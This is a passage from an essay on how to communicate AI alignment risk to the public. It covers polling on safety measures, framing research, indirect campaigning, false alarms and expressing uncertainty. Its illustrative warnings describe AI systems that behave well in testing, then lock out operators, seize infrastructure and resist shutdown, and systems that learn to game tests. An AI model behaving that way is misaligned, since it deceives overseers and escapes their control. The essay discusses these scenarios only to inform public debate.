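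Cities can act faster still. New Orleans had paused new data centres by July 2026, and a city council can do this without settling what to do about AI in general. Nationally, AI laws have to compete with every other issue. In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last of the 13 issues they said they cared about (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, who had been a leading target of the AI industry in his unsuccessful campaign for Congress. Members of Congress may therefore lose few votes by opposing a popular safety measure, but may face a well-funded opponent if they support it.

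### Support for each measure

The table covers American opinion only. "Officials" are the local officials of 2022 and 2023.

| Measure | Harm it addresses | Support | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards | Both | 86%, even if AI slows down (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Good, but many people may not see a slowdown as a cost |
| Slowing AI development | Both, by allowing more time | 47%, with another 30% for stopping (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Good |
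| Pause until systems are safe | Sudden | 30% when slowing is an option; just under two-thirds when people can support both | Fair; the second figure is from an advocacy group |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sudden | 58% oppose companies building it (Mousicos); over two-thirds back a bill with a ban and a pause | Fair; definitions differ |
| Kill switch | Sudden | Participants in favour (Engagious) | Weak; focus groups without percentages |
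| Binding international agreement | Sudden | Most of the conservative men who worried about China (Engagious) | Very weak |
| Incident reporting | Both | Participants in favour (Engagious) | Weak; focus groups without percentages |
| Company liability | Both | A majority (Public First) | Weak; undated poll |
| Limits on local data centres | Mainly local costs | 61% oppose one in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Good on local opposition, poor on whether people want to slow AI |
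| Retraining | Slow | 76% of officials (Hatz and colleagues) | Old; not the general public |
| Stronger competition law | Slow | 58% of officials (Hatz and colleagues) | Old; not the general public |
| Universal basic income | Slow | 24% of officials, with 58% against (Hatz and colleagues) | Old; not the general public |
| Tax on the use of AI | Slow | More against than for (Public First) | Weak; undated poll |
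| Limits on AI in court decisions | Slow | 55% of officials (Hatz and colleagues) | Old; covers one kind of decision |
| Limits on AI systems' ownership of assets | Slow | Unknown | Little or no polling |

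## How to describe alignment risk accurately to the public

A campaigner who wants a pause in AI development has a reason to describe a sudden takeover, and one who wants limits on automated decisions has a reason to describe a slow decline, regardless of which danger is more likely. AI safety groups are also under more pressure to keep their messages simple. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they have begun making social media videos, after a decade in which wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. A one-minute video has little room for the qualifications a policy paper can include.

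Campaigners can reasonably choose which features of a danger to stress. But to be accurate, they can't claim more about its probability, severity or timing than the evidence supports, or encourage listeners to assume more.

### One risk in three versions

Suppose a campaigner writes three versions of the same warning, all with the same opening. The probability and the date are invented:

> There is about a 5% chance that by 2045 people will have permanently lost control of their governments and economies to AI systems with goals nobody intended.

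The sudden version continues:

> It could happen within days. A company trains a system that behaves well in every test, then releases it. Once the system is running on enough computers, it locks out its operators and takes over communications and weapons, and nobody can switch it off.

The gradual version continues:

> People could lose control to AI systems over many years, without any moment of takeover. Companies and ministries would hand one decision after another to systems that meet their official targets but neglect what people wanted. By the time this became obvious, nobody would be able to do the work without them.

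The combined version continues:

> People could lose control of AI slowly at first and then within days. Companies and ministries would hand one decision after another to AI systems that behave well in every test. By the time some of these systems stopped following instructions, they would already be running the power grid, the banks and the army.

| Version | What it leaves out | Policies it points to |
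|---|---|---|
| Sudden | How people came to depend on AI, and the years in which they could have changed course | Tests before release, a shutdown power, a pause |
| Gradual | Systems that behave differently once testing is over, and the chance that time runs out quickly | Limits on automated decisions, audits, keeping staff who can do the work |
| Combined | The chance that either stage happens without the other | Both sets of policies, which makes for a longer list of demands |

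The shared opening guards against the misunderstanding Christiano encountered, when readers took a slower process to mean a milder outcome. But readers could still take the 5% as the probability of the story that follows. The figure covers every way of losing control, so any one story must be less likely.

People tend to think a scenario is more likely when it includes more detail, even though each detail is another thing that has to happen. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people thought a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America from any cause. AI researchers may make the same mistake. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, their median estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5%. The median was 10% when the question named people's inability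 to control AI as the cause, although that is only one possible cause. Different researchers answered the two questions, so chance may explain some of the gap. A campaigner who describes a specific scenario can reduce the problem by adding "this is only one of the ways it could happen".

All three versions also need a sentence about what would help, since warnings are more effective when people believe the remedy will work. In the gradual version, that sentence could mention a threshold, such as the year when a ministry could no longer operate without its software.

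### Goals without a mind

The three versions describe AI systems as having goals and refusing to obey, which goes against the advice of the FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies how to talk about social issues. Its toolkit for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), advises against describing AI as if it had its own "intentions, motivations, or agency". The longer report behind it, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, adding that it isn't conscious, and then explaining that people choose the data, design the system and decide how to use the results. The report also suggests saying that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" society's biases.

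This advice is meant to make harm from AI look like the result of human choices, which laws can change. In focus groups and interviews, participants who had argued that AI could one day "take over" seemed reassured when they heard that it has no consciousness. The FrameWorks Institute counts this as a success because people who are less preoccupied with existential fears can concentrate on what they can control.

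An AI system could do great harm in pursuit of the wrong goal without being aware of anything, so a lack of consciousness is no reassurance about alignment risk. A chess program, for example, will take an undefended queen without being conscious of wanting to win.

The experiments behind the advice tested messages about how AI works and how it becomes biased, not about alignment risk. FrameWorks Institute ran three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023 with 7,867 Americans, who read either one of these short messages or nothing. Explaining human involvement reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by roughly 4% to 6%. The echo metaphor made people 6.5% more likely to agree that biased generative AI causes harm when the text also mentioned powerful interests, compared with 1.75% when it mentioned only bias. The surveys also asked about policies, including a halt to AI development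 until an independent assessment, but the published graphs show only changes in understanding. The last survey ended in the month OpenAI released GPT-4, long before AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems.

The advice to keep people in view is still useful, because alignment risk also results from human choices. A campaigner could say, "The company rewarded the system for passing tests. The system learned to do whatever passes tests, which may not be what the company wanted." This explains how a system can learn the wrong goal without suggesting that it is resentful or ambitious. But the explanation is incomplete unless the campaigner adds that a system might behave well during testing and differently afterwards, which is much of what makes alignment risk harder to deal with than an ordinary software fault.

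### Campaigning on jobs to prevent a catastrophe

Some campaigners would avoid these difficulties by talking about jobs and children instead of alignment. Trippenbach and colleagues hope public anger about everyday harms will push politicians to pass laws that also guard against catastrophe. For example, a law passed because of chatbot-related suicides could require safety tests, independent audits and whistleblower protection. They compare this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security became parts of a single issue, "the environment".

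They also call the outcome "contingent". A campaign about chatbots might achieve only parental controls or an age limit, which would satisfy the public without giving any regulator the means to inspect advanced AI. They think campaigners would have to present each everyday harm as evidence that AI needs broader rules.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a British example of a law that reached well beyond the harm that prompted it. After the death of Molly Russell, a schoolgirl who had seen harmful content on Instagram, her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act. The act covers far more than the content she saw, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. The post concedes that the step from laws like this to rules for the most advanced AI is "unproven". It also notes that California passed a law on companion chatbots in the same 2025 session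 as SB 53, its law on the largest AI developers. Concern for children evidently didn't crowd out rules on catastrophic risk, but it may not have helped them either, because SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, which was about catastrophe from the start.

Critics doubt that support would carry over. Testers check children's chatbots for sexual content or encouragement of self-harm, and parents may see no reason to pay for tests of whether a system resists shutdown. In a reply to the post, one reader called extinction risk "massively overblown" and said they would never join a movement devoted solely to it, but would join one about plainly visible harms. That reader would support the chatbot law but might oppose a pause.

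The other objection is that audiences may feel misled. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that hiding one's real concern is dishonest and that people are good at noticing. A speaker who privately considers job loss a side issue will tend to make arguments about it that seem slightly "off". According to the website, hiding the concern has already backfired various times.

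This objection is a strong argument against hiding a belief, but a weak one against starting with a different belief. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer, in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that job loss and similar harms are what people are feeling now, and that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet". A speaker who worries about both jobs and catastrophe can honestly begin with jobs, as the Engagious script does before openly moving on to catastrophe.

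Campaigners couldn't keep an indirect strategy secret. Trippenbach and colleagues have published theirs, and opponents read such research. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a British message test to warn of a "flood of messages" against AI based on warfare and the environment. An opponent could read a published strategy aloud at a parents' meeting. Campaigners can test a strategy by asking whether they would be comfortable explaining all of it at that meeting themselves.

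The evidence on both objections is thin. The broad support for safety measures in the Engagious groups doesn't show what people recruited through a campaign on jobs alone would support, because the participants had heard about catastrophe in the same script. In a better study, researchers would recruit people with a message about jobs and return a month later. They would tell a random half that the organisers' main worry was losing control of AI, then ask everyone whether they trusted the organisers and supported shutdown tests and a pause. If trust and support were much lower in the half that was told, the critics would be right about the harm from indirect campaigning.

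### What false alarms cost

Even a sincere warning can damage the speaker's credibility if nothing happens. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation", in which exaggerated claims about today's AI leave people unprepared for a much more capable system.

Tornado warnings offer the best evidence on this danger, because about three-quarters of American ones are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different proportions of false alarms. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where that proportion was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. Issuing warnings more readily catches more tornadoes but also produces more false alarms, and Simmons and Sutter concluded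 that the weather service couldn't reduce casualties by changing how readily it issued warnings.

Survey evidence is less worrying. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, in counties where on average nearly nine in ten warnings had been false. Respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and a county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether they took protective action. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely also notice the mistakes.

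Lim and colleagues describe the earlier research as mixed. In one study, the actual false alarm rate predicted what people did but not how common they thought false alarms were. Another found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the National Weather Service. Deaths are a better measure than people's recollections, but areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that Simmons and Sutter's model missed. On balance, false alarms probably make people somewhat less responsive to warnings without making them ignore warnings altogether.

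AI warnings may lose credibility more easily after false alarms than tornado warnings do. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, whereas a pause in AI development could cost companies billions. Tornadoes happen often enough that people remember why the warnings exist, but if an extinction warning came true, nobody would be left to learn from it. Tornado warnings also come from one agency, while dozens of people make public predictions about AI, and listeners may blame all of them when one person's predicted date turns out to be wrong.

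Forecasts of gradual harm can miss their dates too. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists after those five years had passed. People who read the 2026 forecast in Menon and Zhang's experiment and still have the same job have some reason to doubt the next forecast.

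How much credibility a missed date should cost depends on how confident the speaker was. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker's estimate is right, and that otherwise there is no danger at all. If the speaker gave a 10% chance of disaster by 2030 and nothing happens, the listener's confidence should fall only to about 47%:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

If the speaker gave a 95% chance, the same calculation with 0.05 in place of 0.9 gives about 5%. The confident speaker therefore loses nearly all credibility, while the cautious one loses almost none. Real listeners may remember the date and forget the percentage, so cautious speakers should repeat the percentage whenever they mention the date.

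### How small a chance deserves attention

If a speaker gives a low probability, listeners may reply that the danger isn't worth worrying about. But in *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the Nature editorial against doomsday talk, the philosopher Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price's argument depends on one kind of mistake being worse than another. An emergency department admits many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one could be fatal. Criminal courts do the reverse and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. If wrongly dismissing a warning about AI could kill eight billion people, Price argues, the burden of proof should fall mainly on those who want to dismiss it.

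Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial flying as a very rough guide, with about one serious accident in ten million flights. With about 36 million flights a year, that rate still means three or four serious accidents annually, which would be too many if each one could end humanity. It is also unclear what would count as a "flight" in AI development.

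Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody has solid probabilities for AI disasters. He replies that risk managers must often rely on rough expert judgement, as the Challenger engineers did, because doing nothing is also a choice. The second is that the principle would let anyone block anything by imagining a sufficiently terrible outcome, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price thinks this concern is reasonable in general but doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

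That reply makes the argument depend on the experts, who disagree widely. The argument is still useful to communicators, because the voters Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed already considered existential risks very damaging but unlikely. A campaigner can agree that these risks are unlikely and argue that even a 1% chance is too high. This argument justifies research, testing and serious attention from institutions such as Nature. It doesn't settle whether a pause would do more good than harm, and it doesn't justify describing a small chance as a large one.

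### Saying how uncertain the danger is

Campaigners may be able to admit uncertainty without losing much public trust. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of that fall came from vague wording, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower. Numerical ranges reduced trust less.

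These figures came from official statistics, where the range reflects known limits of measurement, whereas uncertainty about AI mostly comes from disagreement among experts. A 2020 review by Gustafson and Rice found that ranges and probabilities usually had neutral or positive effects on audiences, while reports of disagreement among experts often had negative ones. Being honest about AI risk may therefore reduce trust more than the results on unemployment figures suggest.

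Hiding the uncertainty can do more harm later than disclosing it. In a British experiment that Batteux and colleagues published in 2022, people read a mock government announcement about COVID-19 vaccines that was either confident or open about what was unknown, then read information that conflicted with it. The conflicting information had a larger negative effect on those who had read the confident version. This gives a campaigner who expects opponents to quote sceptical experts a reason to mention the disagreement first.

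A campaigner giving the 5% warning could use the AI Impacts survey to explain where the number comes from: "Nobody can measure this risk. When researchers surveyed AI experts in 2023, the typical estimate was 5%, but many said it was close to zero and more than a third said 10% or higher." The year matters because AI has advanced a great deal since then, and some of those experts will have changed their minds.
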